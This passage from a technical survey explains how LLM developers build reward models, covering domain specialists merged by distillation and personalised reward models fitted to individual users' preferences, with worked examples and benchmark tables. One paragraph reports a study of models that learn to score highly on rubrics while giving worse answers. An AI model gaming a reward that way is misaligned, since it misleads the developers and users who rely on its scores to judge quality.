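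The flatmate request goes to a reward model. After this first stage, NVIDIA also trains several copies of the language model as specialists, including one for chat. To train the chat specialist, a reward model compares each of its answers with a fixed answer from another company's model, Gemma 4 31B, and scores it on separate criteria. NVIDIA averages those scores to get the reward. Suppose the criteria were warmth and brevity, each out of five. An answer with 5 for warmth and 3 for brevity would earn the same reward as one with 3 for warmth and 5 for brevity, even though a person who wants comfort would prefer the first and a person who wants two sentences to say at the kitchen table would prefer the second.

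Contest problems go to a different specialist, whose training prompts are 90% science, 5% maths and 5% coding. NVIDIA then combines the specialists by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. The model from the first stage, now the student, answers each prompt, and the specialist for that domain gives its own probability for every word the student wrote. The push on each word is

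push = log(specialist's probability / student's probability)

If the specialist gives a word a probability of 60% and the student gives it 30%, the push is +0.69. If the specialist gives it only 10%, the push is −1.10. So the student learns about code from one specialist and about flatmates from another. All users get the same student.

This arrangement avoids two problems that separate reward models seemed to raise in the previous section. The first was where to draw the borders between domains. NVIDIA routes prompts only during training, when each one has a label, so it never has to decide which domain a real user's request belongs to. The reward router in *AgentOmnia* (2026), a system for training AI agents, also relies on labels in the data. A request that mixes domains is still scored according to its label.

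The other problem was that reward models for different domains don't score on the same scale. GRPO largely removes this difference because it standardises the rewards for each prompt separately. But it also removes information about how much better one answer is than another. Scores of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 have the same effect on training as scores of 1, 3 and 5. If the judge gives several competent pieces of advice nearly equal scores, training can still push the model hard towards the one with the highest score, and some of that push will be noise.

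### Why the experts train separately

NVIDIA's specialists are the language models that write answers, not the reward models that score them. A developer may train such specialists separately because learning one skill interferes with another, but a single reward model might still be able to score both skills.

Developers now commonly train separate expert models. DeepSeek distilled more than ten into one model. The Chinese company Kuaishou trained five for programming alone, covering software engineering, web development, terminal use, web search and general requests, according to its *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026). In *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on a later Moonshot model, Diogenes lists nine experts, divided by domain and reasoning effort.

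*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a report on a company's in-house model, gives the most direct evidence of interference between rewards. When the developers trained one model on the rewards for following instructions, calling software functions and answering general requests, it improved on the other rewards but consistently got worse at following instructions, becoming less strict about the user's constraints. Training for a long time on a single domain damaged the model's general abilities. The developers therefore trained three experts and merged them by blending their weights, without distillation.

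Other developers have trained on many tasks together successfully. Z.ai mixed maths, science, code and tool use in roughly equal parts and made significant gains in all four. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained on almost all its verifiable tasks at once, because it expected the mixture to prevent the model from getting worse at any of them. It gave software engineering a separate stage only because those tasks run much more slowly. Perhaps interference between tasks depends on how much their rewards differ. Z.ai's four domains all used right-or-wrong rewards, whereas a strict word limit can easily conflict with a reward for thorough answers.

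Distillation doesn't remove the conflict entirely. DeepSeek says distillation avoids the losses that come from blending weights or mixing rewards, but its description of the method includes no figures to support this. NVIDIA found that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then fell as training continued. It therefore split distillation into two stages and used the coding and reasoning specialists only in the first.

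### What developers gain from dividing rewards

Few published experiments compare a divided reward with a single one. StepFun tested two ways of checking answers in science and maths. After 450 training steps, results were 2.0% better on average with a language model as the checker than with a standard maths program. This may be because a program can reject a correct answer for the way it is written. If so, the result supports choosing a checker suited to the task, but it is unrelated to people's preferences.

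An experiment on research reports comes closer to testing preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used people's preferences between reports to train a model to write a new rubric for each question. A general rubric might score how well a report is organised, while one for a question about heat pumps could score whether it covers running costs in cold weather. An AI agent trained with the model's rubrics wrote better reports, on every quality measured, than one trained with general rubrics written by people. But the model's rubrics also beat GPT-5's, so some of the gain probably came from learning what people prefer rather than from having a rubric for each question.

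A reward for one kind of task can also teach habits that help with others. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) trained five add-ons for NVIDIA's model, each on one dataset. The coding add-on raised the model's score on a software engineering benchmark from 86.9% to 92.1%. The add-on trained on questions about PDF documents raised the model's score on an office automation benchmark by 8.0 points, even though the training involved none of that benchmark's software tools. With this add-on, the model was more likely to read the benchmark's spreadsheets.

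Gains in chat are harder to establish, because the developer's judge model may not rate answers as people do. On NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Nemotron 3.5 Super won 52.7% of comparisons and the older Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is more than four times as large, won 34.3%. Votes by people on Arena showed no such improvement. After an adjustment for style, Super was rated 1420 and Ultra 1426, a difference well within the margin of error. Without the adjustment, Ultra led by 32 points, which means it would win about 55% of direct comparisons. Matching a much larger model may still be an achievement, but the internal benchmark greatly overstates the difference people notice.

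Rubrics have a similar weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies models that learn to score well on a rubric while giving worse answers. Its training runs reduce the reward for responses longer than 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), presumably because longer responses have more chances to satisfy each criterion.

### Correctness or taste?

Successful developers use a different scorer for almost every task, but this is weaker evidence for domain-specialised reward models than it first appears, because most of the divisions would still make sense if everybody wanted the same thing in every domain. People want correct answers in both maths and code, and the scorers differ because checking a proof and running a program require different tools.

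The same is true of some of the written criteria. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict what a computer will display after an action, and an LLM judge scores each prediction on the same five qualities in every domain. The judge's instructions vary by domain, partly so that it doesn't penalise the model for getting unpredictable details such as timestamps wrong. These differences make the scores more accurate without changing what counts as a good prediction.

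Cohere divided the training of *Command A* (2025) mainly by skill. It merged experts in areas such as coding, then trained the merged model further using a reward model fitted to human preferences. Cohere explains that human preferences, including those about tone and style, affect everything the model does, whereas coding is a specific capability. The final stage was not completely general, because Cohere also added preference pairs for maths, coding and following instructions.

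Z.ai's treatment of open-ended tasks is the best evidence in these reports of specialisation by taste. Some of its rewards cover qualities that matter in any answer, such as accuracy and empathy. Others are specific to writing, role-play, translation and other tasks, because Z.ai believes that each needs its own signals. This is plausible, since a translator should stay faithful to the original while a role-playing partner should invent things. Z.ai is assuming that the domain shift, α(d), is large. However, in describing these rewards, it neither measures that shift nor compares them with a single reward for all open-ended tasks.

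Like the annotation rules in HelpSteer3-Preference, a rubric for each task replaces individual tastes with a standard that somebody chose, so it doesn't show what people want from that task either. Z.ai also uses answers by skilled human writers as examples of style, because training on a model's own answers tends to make them wordy and formulaic. This may well improve the writing for most readers, but it makes the writers' tastes the standard for everyone.

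### Where the user comes in

None of the rewards that NVIDIA, DeepSeek and Z.ai describe in their latest reports depends on who the user is. In the sections on reinforcement learning, the developers don't mention separate rewards for groups of users or rewards for using what a model remembers about someone. A user can still influence the answer in two ways.

One way users can choose between different rewards for the same request is through a reasoning-effort setting. DeepSeek trains separate experts for three levels of effort, each with a different length penalty, and then combines them in one model. NVIDIA does something similar with about 4% of its reinforcement learning prompts. In the resulting medium-effort mode, the model uses less than half as many tokens but loses about 9% of its accuracy. The setting controls how long the model reasons, but the reports don't describe comparable settings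 for tone or level of detail.

Users can also state their preferences as instructions, which developers reward models for following. StepFun uses automatic checks, and in *GLM-4.5* (2025) Z.ai combined fixed rules, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques. The experiments with add-ons show that this training can help a stated preference last. Nemotron 3.5 Super often answered the latest message without applying a condition the user had set earlier. After training on single requests with constraints, it followed earlier conditions better, and its score on a benchmark of longer conversations rose by 8.3 points.

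Instructions are still an unreliable substitute for a personalised reward. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints that a program can verify, Nemotron 3.5 Super satisfied 71% and Nemotron 3 Ultra 83%. No program can verify a request such as "don't lecture me", so a learned reward model or an LLM judge has to score it, and will apply the same standard of lecturing to everyone. Users also have to know what they want, and someone who has only seen long answers may not think to ask for a short one.

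## How are reward models fitted to people, and where does it help?

A personalised reward model learns what a user likes from their choices, so the user doesn't need to know what to ask for. The main obstacle is that one person makes far too few choices between answers to train a neural network. Most methods therefore learn as much as they can from everyone's choices and fit only a few numbers to each person.

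### Shared features, personal weights

The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues replaces the single score of an ordinary reward model with a list of d features. A neural network computes them from the prompt x and the answer y. Each person u has a weight for each feature, and the reward is the weighted sum:

r(u, x, y) = w(u) · φ(x, y) = w₁(u)·φ₁(x, y) + … + w_d(u)·φ_d(x, y)

The training data consists of ordinary preference pairs plus an anonymous ID for each annotator. Training works as it does for an ordinary reward model, except that the model uses the annotator's own weights to compute the difference in score between two answers. Each label adjusts both those weights and the shared network. Nobody has to name the features, because the network learns contrasts between answers that help explain many annotators' choices, including contrasts that some annotators like and others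 dislike.

For a new person, the network stays fixed and only that person's weights have to be fitted. This is a logistic regression, which is quick and can't get stuck in a poor solution.

Suppose two of the features are brevity and warmth, and Ana starts with a weight of 0 on both. She compares two answers about her lease, where A is two units briefer and one unit less warm than B. The model gives A a 50% chance of being picked, and Ana picks A. A training step changes each weight by the step size (say 0.2), times the probability the model gave to the answer she rejected (0.5), times the difference between A and B on that feature. Her weight on brevity rises to 0.2 and her weight on warmth falls to −0.1, so the model would now give A a 62% chance. But Ana may have nothing against warmth, and checking this requires a pair in which the shorter answer is also the warmer one.

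Barreto and colleagues used simulated users to measure how many labels it takes to fit a reward model to a new person. Each user chose between answers in about 61,000 pairs, based on liking or disliking each of 13 properties, such as length, the share of adverbs, and the share of words repeated from the prompt. The training data included the users' choices but not the properties, so the model had to learn those from the choices. They trained on 60 users and tested on 500 others. A shared reward model predicted the new users' choices correctly 62.6% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of a reward-feature model with 32 features.

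| Labels from the new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 79.0% |

With five labels or fewer, the personalised model did worse than the shared one, and with ten it was clearly better.

The annotator IDs were essential. Barreto and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model without IDs and then fitted personal weights to its internal features. With ten labels per user, accuracy was 62.9%, hardly better than with no personalisation. When some people like a property and others dislike it, the effects largely cancel in pooled data, so training does little to make the model represent that property. A developer who may want to personalise later therefore has to record from the start which annotator gave each label.

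These simulated users are much easier to model than people, because they never contradict themselves. Based on Fradkin and colleagues' estimates from Arena votes, thirty votes from a real person would account for only about 40% of the variation in people's taste for length, which is just one feature. Barreto and colleagues also ran a test meant to represent groups of real users, but they used existing reward models in place of people. They kept only the pairs on which at least three of these reward models disagreed with the majority. That choice favours personalisation, but the reward-feature model still only matched the shared model in some cases.

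Each simulated user also has the same tastes on every prompt, which suits the method because it normally gives each person one set of weights for all domains. If 25 of Ana's 30 labels come from code, her weights will mostly reflect her taste in code, and the model will also use them to score answers about her lease. Features that vary with the domain could prevent this, but the network has to learn them.

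Barreto and colleagues also proved a result that bears on how to spend a labelling budget. If m annotators give n labels each, the error on the training data can differ from the error on new people by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to

√((V₁/n + V₂) / m)

Here V₁ is how much the model's error varies from pair to pair for the same person, and V₂ is how much its average error varies between people. More labels from the same annotators reduce only the V₁ term, while more annotators reduce both. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest with one label per annotator. A developer can learn almost nothing about a person's weights from one label, so this isn't practical, but the bound is still a reason to prefer 1,000 people with 30 labels each to 100 people with 300.

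### A better starting point

A new user's first few labels can make predictions worse, so the starting weights matter. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta Reward Modeling, a method for finding the starting weights from which a few labels lead to the best predictions. Training simulates a new user by updating the weights on a tenth of one person's labels and testing the result on the rest. It then changes the shared starting weights and features so that the same update would have worked better. People whose choices remain hard to predict count for more in this second step.

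Cai and colleagues tested the method on real people's choices in PRISM and in the Reddit summarisation data. They compared it with a shared model and with LoRe, which has the same structure as the reward-feature model. All three used the same underlying representation of the text.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| LoRe (shared features, personal weights) | 63.0% | 68.3% |
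| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 68.8% |

The gains of half a point and one point are far smaller than those for simulated users. On PRISM, none of the other personalised methods beat the shared model, partly because each person has only about six conversations, half of which Cai and colleagues kept for testing. The Reddit annotators each supplied 50 to 100 labels for fitting, and several methods did slightly better than the shared model on their data.

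Cai and colleagues report that their method also helps the worst-served users. It predicted 37.9% of choices correctly for the worst-served tenth of PRISM's participants, more than the alternatives did. An accuracy below 50% could reflect tastes that run against the average, or it could be chance. The typical PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, which leaves about ten for testing. With so few, a model that was right 65% of the time for everybody would still average about 37% for the unluckiest tenth.

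### Gains follow disagreement

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. The simplest personalised method trains a separate reward model for each person. Others train one shared model that also receives the user's ID, a learned description of the user, or a summary of the user's past choices. Another shows a language model the user's three past choices that are most similar to the current one.

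The datasets differ greatly in how much their "users" disagree, and only one of them contains people.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | How often each user agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | simulated personas | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | eight reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR (Reddit summaries) | five annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

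Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS, whose designers gave the personas opposite tastes in expertise, level of detail and style. When users disagreed strongly, the best and worst methods differed by up to 36%. On TL;DR, every method except the one based on similar past choices did about as well as the shared model.

Dong and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how much users disagree and how consistent each user is. The results fit that conclusion, but three datasets are too few to rule out that the methods work on simulated users and hardly at all on people. A shortage of labels probably doesn't explain the TL;DR result, because Dong and colleagues picked the five annotators with the most labels, and Cai and colleagues count about 3,750 labels per person among the 40 annotators they kept from the same data. The five annotators may have similar tastes in summaries.

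The separate models were the second most accurate approach. The best method, which combines a learned description of each user with training on everyone's labels, was up to 6% better. But average accuracy can hide poor results for unusual users. In Personal-LLM, one of the eight reward models that act as users agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The shared model failed to predict this user's choices, while the separate model succeeded. The method with the best average succeeded only partly, probably because the other users' labels pulled its predictions towards the majority.

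Personalising a reward model can also make it worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a model that was already good at both and continued training it on one user's preferences. Its scores on a standard benchmark of these abilities fell by up to 20% after training on the two synthetic datasets, which changed the model most, but hardly fell after training on TL;DR.

They call this a personalisation tax, but they compare against the model before any further training. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar loss of general accuracy when they trained reward models on one domain, so some of the damage may come from training on any narrow data. A control model trained on pooled labels from the same datasets would show how much. Fitting a few weights to frozen features should do less harm, because the shared network doesn't change. It could still do some harm if fitting to a user's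 labels gave a low weight to a feature that tracks safety.

### Answers that differ enough to choose between

The update changes each of Ana's weights in proportion to how much the two answers differ on that feature. If both answers are equally warm, we learn nothing from her choice about how much she values warmth.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. The answers differed in whether they reflected traditional or secular values and whether they stressed security or self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers reflected secular values and self-expression, matching only 41% of people's preferences. On average,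 only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model included a traditional one.

Zhang and colleagues addressed this by asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. In a further experiment, they had an LLM judge label pairs of answers according to one value at a time, then trained language models on the labels. Models trained on independently written answers, including PRISM's original answers from 21 models, expressed the value hardly more than before. Those trained on answers written together won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons against their untrained versions.

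Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. The median annotator held 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. This makes it much better suited to studying individual tastes, but its annotators will also disagree more than they would over two ordinary chatbot answers. Once in use, a personalised reward model also needs varied answers from the language model it trains, because knowing the user's taste won't help it choose between four nearly identical ones.

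### Which tastes vary most

Movva and colleagues used Community Alignment to find which features discovered by WIMHF divide people. For each feature, they fitted a random-slopes model, in which every annotator has their own weight and the weights follow a bell curve around the average. The standard deviation of that curve, τ, measures how much people differ. The method allows for error in each annotator's estimated weight, so noise alone shouldn't produce a large τ.

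The table shows the five features with the largest τ. Movva and colleagues estimate the 18% in the last column, and the other percentages follow from the same bell curve.

| Feature of the answer | Average weight | τ | Annotators who lean the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs in place of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Plain prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
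| Practical suggestions without ethical or political critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflection in place of practical detail | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

People disagree over formatting about twice as much as over anything else, even though Zhang and colleagues designed the answers to differ in values. In the study of diverging preferences described earlier, length and format were also among the most common causes of disagreement.

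Some of the spread may come from differences in what people asked, because annotators wrote many of their own prompts and the random-slopes model has no term for the type of request. Repeating the analysis on only the prompts that at least ten people judged would remove much of this confound.

Movva and colleagues then personalised only the weight on paragraphs and lists. They estimated the average weight from annotators with few labels, then adjusted it for each of the others using up to 16 of that person's conversations. The AUC on the remaining conversations rose by at most 1.1%. They needed fewer conversations when they chose those in which the format differed most, as expected from the rule for updating weights.

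This does not show the most that personalisation can do, because Movva and colleagues deliberately personalised only one feature. They did so because catering to a taste for lists is harmless, whereas adapting to someone's politics could create an echo chamber. They say that methods without this restriction may gain more.

Still, the published weights suggest that knowing each annotator's taste for paragraphs or lists perfectly would improve accuracy only slightly. If two answers differ by one standard deviation in how much they use paragraphs rather than lists, and are otherwise equal, a shared model always prefers the list and is right about 59% of the time. A model that knew each annotator's exact weight would be right about 61% of the time. The gain is small because most people prefer the list, and those who don't mostly have weak preferences.

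The gain from personalisation depends heavily on the average weight. If people varied just as much but the average weight were zero, knowing each person's weight would add about 8 percentage points instead of 2. If the average were twice as strong, the gain would be about 0.3 points. Personalisation should therefore help most where tastes vary widely and the average person is nearly indifferent. A change of domain can alter the value of personalisation without changing how much people differ, as in the earlier example of four people who agree on code but split on advice.

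### Domain by domain

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results by domain. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, in three domains: arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. Each question has a rubric listing points that matter to the person who asked it. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to follow the rubric and another to avoid it, and the benchmark counts the first as preferred.

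In the main test, reward models were given the question and the two answers but no information about the user. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash itself, scored at most 75.94%. When Ma and colleagues also gave it the rubric and the user's past questions, it was almost always right. In a separate test, they trained five kinds of personalised reward model, each with and without a profile of the user, on top of language models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The last two columns show the average change in accuracy across the five methods.

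| Domain | Gemini 3 Flash, no user information | Gemini 3 Flash with the rubric | Effect of a profile, 3B models | Effect of a profile, 8B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 72.4% | 97.8% | −1.6 points | +2.1 points |
| Lifestyle and personal development | 75.9% | 99.1% | −1.6 points | +2.8 points |
| Society and culture | 75.5% | 98.6% | −0.7 points | +1.4 points |

The accuracies in the second column measure how hard the pairs are for models. They don't show how much people differ, because only one person's rubric applies to each question, so the benchmark never compares two people's preferences on the same question. The best model's low accuracy in the arts is therefore not evidence that tastes are most personal there. A domain could score low because its rubrics contain unusual demands, or because Gemini was better at writing a plausible answer that ignored them.

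Ma and colleagues describe the two answers in each pair as equally good in general, but their annotators rated the preferred answers 0.4 to 0.7 points higher out of five for helpfulness. A model can therefore do much better than chance by picking the answer that most people would find more useful, even if it ignores personal fit.

The effect of adding a profile is more relevant to our question, and it is small in every domain. Its direction depends on the size of the language model, and the differences between domains are no larger than we would expect from chance. The comparison is also imperfect because, according to the paper's appendix, two of the five methods received some information about the user even without a profile. The profiles describe users' past questions but not their choices between answers, so the comparison doesn't test fitting weights to preference labels.

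Simply adding a user's past questions to the input made standard reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues got better results by training another model to predict a rubric from those questions and having the reward model apply it. This was often more accurate than using no user information, but much less accurate than using the real rubric, so the main difficulty seems to be working out what the user wants.

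Reward models may also be poor at predicting how people judge personalised answers. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), language models inferred facts about real users from their past conversations. Three annotators decided which facts were relevant to a new request, and five language models used those facts to write answers. The annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better than a generic one. Reward models were trained to predict the annotators' ratings, but their predictions correlated with the ratings at only about 0.3.

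The three annotators' ratings correlated at 0.325 with one another. If the annotators were equally reliable, one annotator's ratings would correlate at about 0.4 with the average of the other two, so the reward models were not much worse than a person at this task. The models were also small and trained on only about 1,100 judgements. More importantly, the annotators did not know the users, so they could judge whether an answer seemed well adapted but not whether the user would have liked it. The low correlation is therefore a reason to be cautious about using third parties to evaluate personalisation, but it does not show that users' own tastes are unpredictable.

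None of these studies reports how much fitting a reward model to people's own choices improves its predictions in each domain. Personalized RewardBench comes closest but uses profiles and constructed preferences, and the other comparisons give one figure per dataset. Researchers could get the missing figures from Community Alignment by fitting each annotator's weights as Movva and colleagues did, sorting the remaining conversations into domains such as travel, writing and personal advice, and measuring the gain over the shared model in each. Most annotators would have at most a handful of conversations left in any one domain, but averaging over hundreds of annotators would compensate for the small samples.

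## Can one reward model adapt to both the task and the person?

A single reward model can take in information about both the domain and the person and adjust the standard it uses to score answers, so a developer doesn't have to choose between one model per domain and one per person. Researchers have tried stating that information in words, inferring it from the prompt, and inferring it from the user's past behaviour. Each approach captures some differences between domains and people but misses others.

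### Stating the context

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues split the scoring of answers into two steps, first working out the context and then judging the answers within it. If somebody asks why the sky is blue, one answer might explain the physics and another might start with a flashlight. The prompt alone doesn't settle which is better, but the flashlight answer is better if the context is "explain it to a five-year-old".

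The paper shows that the error in the score gap between two answers is at most the sum of two parts:

error ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

Here Δ is the true gap, Δ̂ is the model's estimate, c is the true context and ĉ is the context the model inferred. Suppose the flashlight answer is 2 points better for this reader. Given the right context, the model would estimate 1.5, but it infers that the reader wants science and estimates −1. The total error is 3, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging the gap even with the right context and 2.5 from inferring the wrong context.

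A more specific context makes it easier to judge which answer is better, but the context itself becomes harder to guess. In the extreme case, the context could be "the flashlight answer is better", which would leave nothing to judge.

To test the judging step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a dataset called Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR). Each prompt has two answers and two contexts, and the better answer changes with the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer stresses nutrition and history, the second economics. The context is either a one-sentence criterion or a scenario, called a use case, such as a pupil finishing a project for a nutrition class or preparing for a business competition.

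They also invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose as each user would. They wrote a context for each category of question in RewardBench, a general test of reward models. These contexts work much like domain labels. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reward model before and after they trained it to use contexts.

| Type of context | Trained to use contexts, none given | Trained to use contexts, context given | Original model, context given |
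|---|---|---|---|
| Category of question | 83.8% | 87.1% | 83.3% |
| Scenario | 51.1% | 96.2% | 74.9% |
| One-sentence criterion | 51.1% | 98.5% | 86.7% |
| User profile | 52.8% | 80.3% | 70.7% |

The category adds little, as we would expect if it is usually clear from the prompt. The gains from scenarios and criteria are huge partly by design, because without them neither answer is better. Profiles help less than criteria, probably because one profile has to cover every prompt and so contains little that is relevant to any particular one.

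A developer can also infer the profile from a user's choices. Accuracy was 63.7% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the profile from two choices and 76.2% when it used 32. These users were simulated, and simulated users are easier to describe than real people.

Stating the context works only if the model uses it. Pitis and colleagues told models to prefer bad answers, which should push agreement with people's votes well below 50%. On Chatbot Arena votes, the original 7-billion-parameter model still agreed 65% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo 39%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well follow such instructions better.

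### A mixture that depends on the prompt

Users rarely state their context, so Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, try to learn the possible standards from ordinary preference pairs. Their model has K scoring functions, called heads, on top of one frozen reward model. A small network, the router, reads the prompt x and gives each head a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The predicted choice is a mixture of the heads' predictions:

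P(A preferred to B | x) = Σₖ P(z = k | x) · σ(rₖ(x, A) − rₖ(x, B))

The hidden variable z stands for the group of people, or the standard, behind a label. P(z = k | x) is the router's weight for head k, and rₖ is that head's score.

Suppose someone asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit. Answer A is two sentences long and answer B explains the law at length. Imagine that MiCRo has three heads that reward brevity, detail and warmth, though its actual heads have no names.

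| Head | Weight | Score gap (A − B) | Chance of choosing A | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.2 | 2 | 88% | 0.18 |
| Detail | 0.5 | −1 | 27% | 0.13 |
| Warmth | 0.3 | 0 | 50% | 0.15 |

The last column adds up to 0.46, so the model gives A a 46% chance of being picked. If the annotator picks A, each head gets credit in proportion to its number in the last column, which is 38% for brevity, 29% for detail and 33% for warmth. Training moves the router's weights for similar prompts towards those shares. It also raises each head's score for A relative to B, especially in heads that have a lot of credit but favoured B. A penalty keeps the router from relying on a single head.

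At this stage, everyone who writes the same prompt gets the same prediction. Shen and colleagues prove that when the population is a mixture of groups, a single Bradley–Terry model can't reduce its error below a certain floor. Their proof doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry form, so the same floor applies to any prediction based only on the prompt and the answers, including the mixture model's. Lowering that floor requires information about who is choosing.

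The second stage supplies some. It adds a statement of what the user wants to the prompt and retrains only the router, using about 50 labelled pairs for each kind of preference. For each pair, it computes target weights:

new weight ∝ old weight × (the chance the head gave to the actual choice)^(1/τ)

If τ were 1, the targets in the example would be the credit shares above. Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or less, which raises the chances to the power of 1,000 or more, so nearly all the weight goes to the head that predicted the choice best. The router then learns to predict these weights from the prompt and the statement. If it learned to give brevity 0.8 and the other two heads 0.1 each for users who ask for short answers, the chance of A would rise from 46% to 78%.

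The next table compares accuracy for a single model, a mixture whose weights are the same for every prompt, and the full method.

| Trained on | Tested on | Single model | Fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| 700,000 general pairs | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

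The 16-point gain on RPR is the least informative because the single model used for comparison was trained on RPR's labels without the criteria, and those labels contradict one another once the criteria are removed. A single model trained on general pairs did much better on the same test, and MiCRo beat it by only 1 point, which could be chance with about 700 test pairs. The comparison also favours MiCRo because only its router learned from the pairs with stated criteria. On RewardBench, which doesn't involve any user's preference, the average rose from 87.4% to 88.7%.

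The "users" here are descriptions of a quality, such as clarity or humour. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that few public datasets contain rich information about real users.

### Weights that depend only on the user's history

Park (2026), in *MoF*, makes the opposite choice and deliberately keeps the current query out of the router. The aim is to make the weights reflect a user's lasting preferences rather than the subject of the moment. The system helps a language model that developers can't retrain, by picking the best of eight candidate answers. It scores answer y to query x as

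score = Σₖ aₖ(user's history) · ψₖ(x, y)

A network condenses up to 128 of the user's past items into a list of numbers, which the router uses to compute the weights aₖ. The three heads with the highest weights, out of seven, score each candidate. The model has the same form as the reward-feature model described earlier, except that a network computes the weights from the user's history, so new users need no separate fitting.

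Park tested the system on tagging films, predicting product ratings, and writing headlines and paper titles. For 1,000 new users, it chose the right film tag 57.7% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a method that puts relevant past items into the prompt.

These tests can't show whether leaving the query out of the router is a good choice. Each user's history comes from the same task as the new query, so the system never has to apply what it learned in one domain to another. No experiment compares this router with one that includes the query.

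A user's history reflects topics as well as tastes. When Park grouped users by their weights, one group's films were about threat and conflict, another's were action and fantasy, and a third's were character dramas. The groups may differ in what they watch as much as in how they would tag the same film.

### Where the interaction goes

In scenario C, two people want short code and long advice, and the other two want the reverse. A router that uses only the prompt gets half of the choices wrong. A router that uses only the person's history can get every choice right, but only if one head rewards short code and long advice and another rewards the reverse. If one head rewards short answers and another rewards long ones, whatever the task, fixed weights for each person also get half of the choices wrong.

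*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) records a user's preferences separately for each past prompt. For each choice the user made, the system searches a list of attributes, such as "concise" or "empathetic", for the few that best explain it. When a new prompt arrives, the system finds the user's most similar past prompt and adds that prompt's attributes to the new one. If Ana asked for a function, the system would add the attributes that explained her choice for an earlier function, and her choice about her lease would have no effect.

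To show that tastes shift in this way, Yu and colleagues describe an annotator who preferred numbered steps for lasagne but flowing text for advice on last-minute studying. This is weak evidence because the rejected lasagne answer said only that there are many great recipes, so the annotator may simply have wanted a recipe. The method also relies on a single past choice, which reveals very little about a person's taste.

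A cheaper assumption comes from robotics. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that context changes how important a feature is while the person's underlying preference stays the same. A hot stove makes distance from the stove matter more, but the person valued safety all along. In the notation used here, this amounts to

w(u,d) = s(d) · p(u)

where p(u) is the person's preference and s(d) is how much the feature matters in domain d. Each person and each domain then needs only one number per feature. The formula does imply an interaction, since people differ more where the feature matters more. But if s(d) is always positive, nobody's preference ever reverses, so it rules out scenario C. Fradkin and colleagues use this form for accuracy, multiplying a user's weight by a factor that depends on the prompt.

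| Design | What sets the weights | What it can represent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRo, first stage | the prompt | domain shifts | all differences between people |
| MiCRo, second stage | the prompt and a stated context | domain shifts, and personal tastes that the context mentions | tastes nobody has stated |
| MoF | the user's history | lasting personal tastes | interactions that no shared head covers |
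| EXACT | the user's most similar past prompt | interactions | evidence from the user's other choices |
| Person × domain | one number for each | tastes that grow or shrink with the domain | tastes that reverse |

MoF can still represent domain shifts, because its heads read the query even though its router doesn't.

### What the heads turn out to represent

Each head in a mixture may not correspond to a group of people. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* examined what such heads learn, using the same architecture as MiCRo. On Reddit data, MiCRo's router hardly used the prompt. Its weights had an entropy of 1.000, where 1 means that every head gets equal weight, and the heads gave similar judgements. This may explain why fixed weights did almost as well as routing in some of Shen and colleagues' tests.

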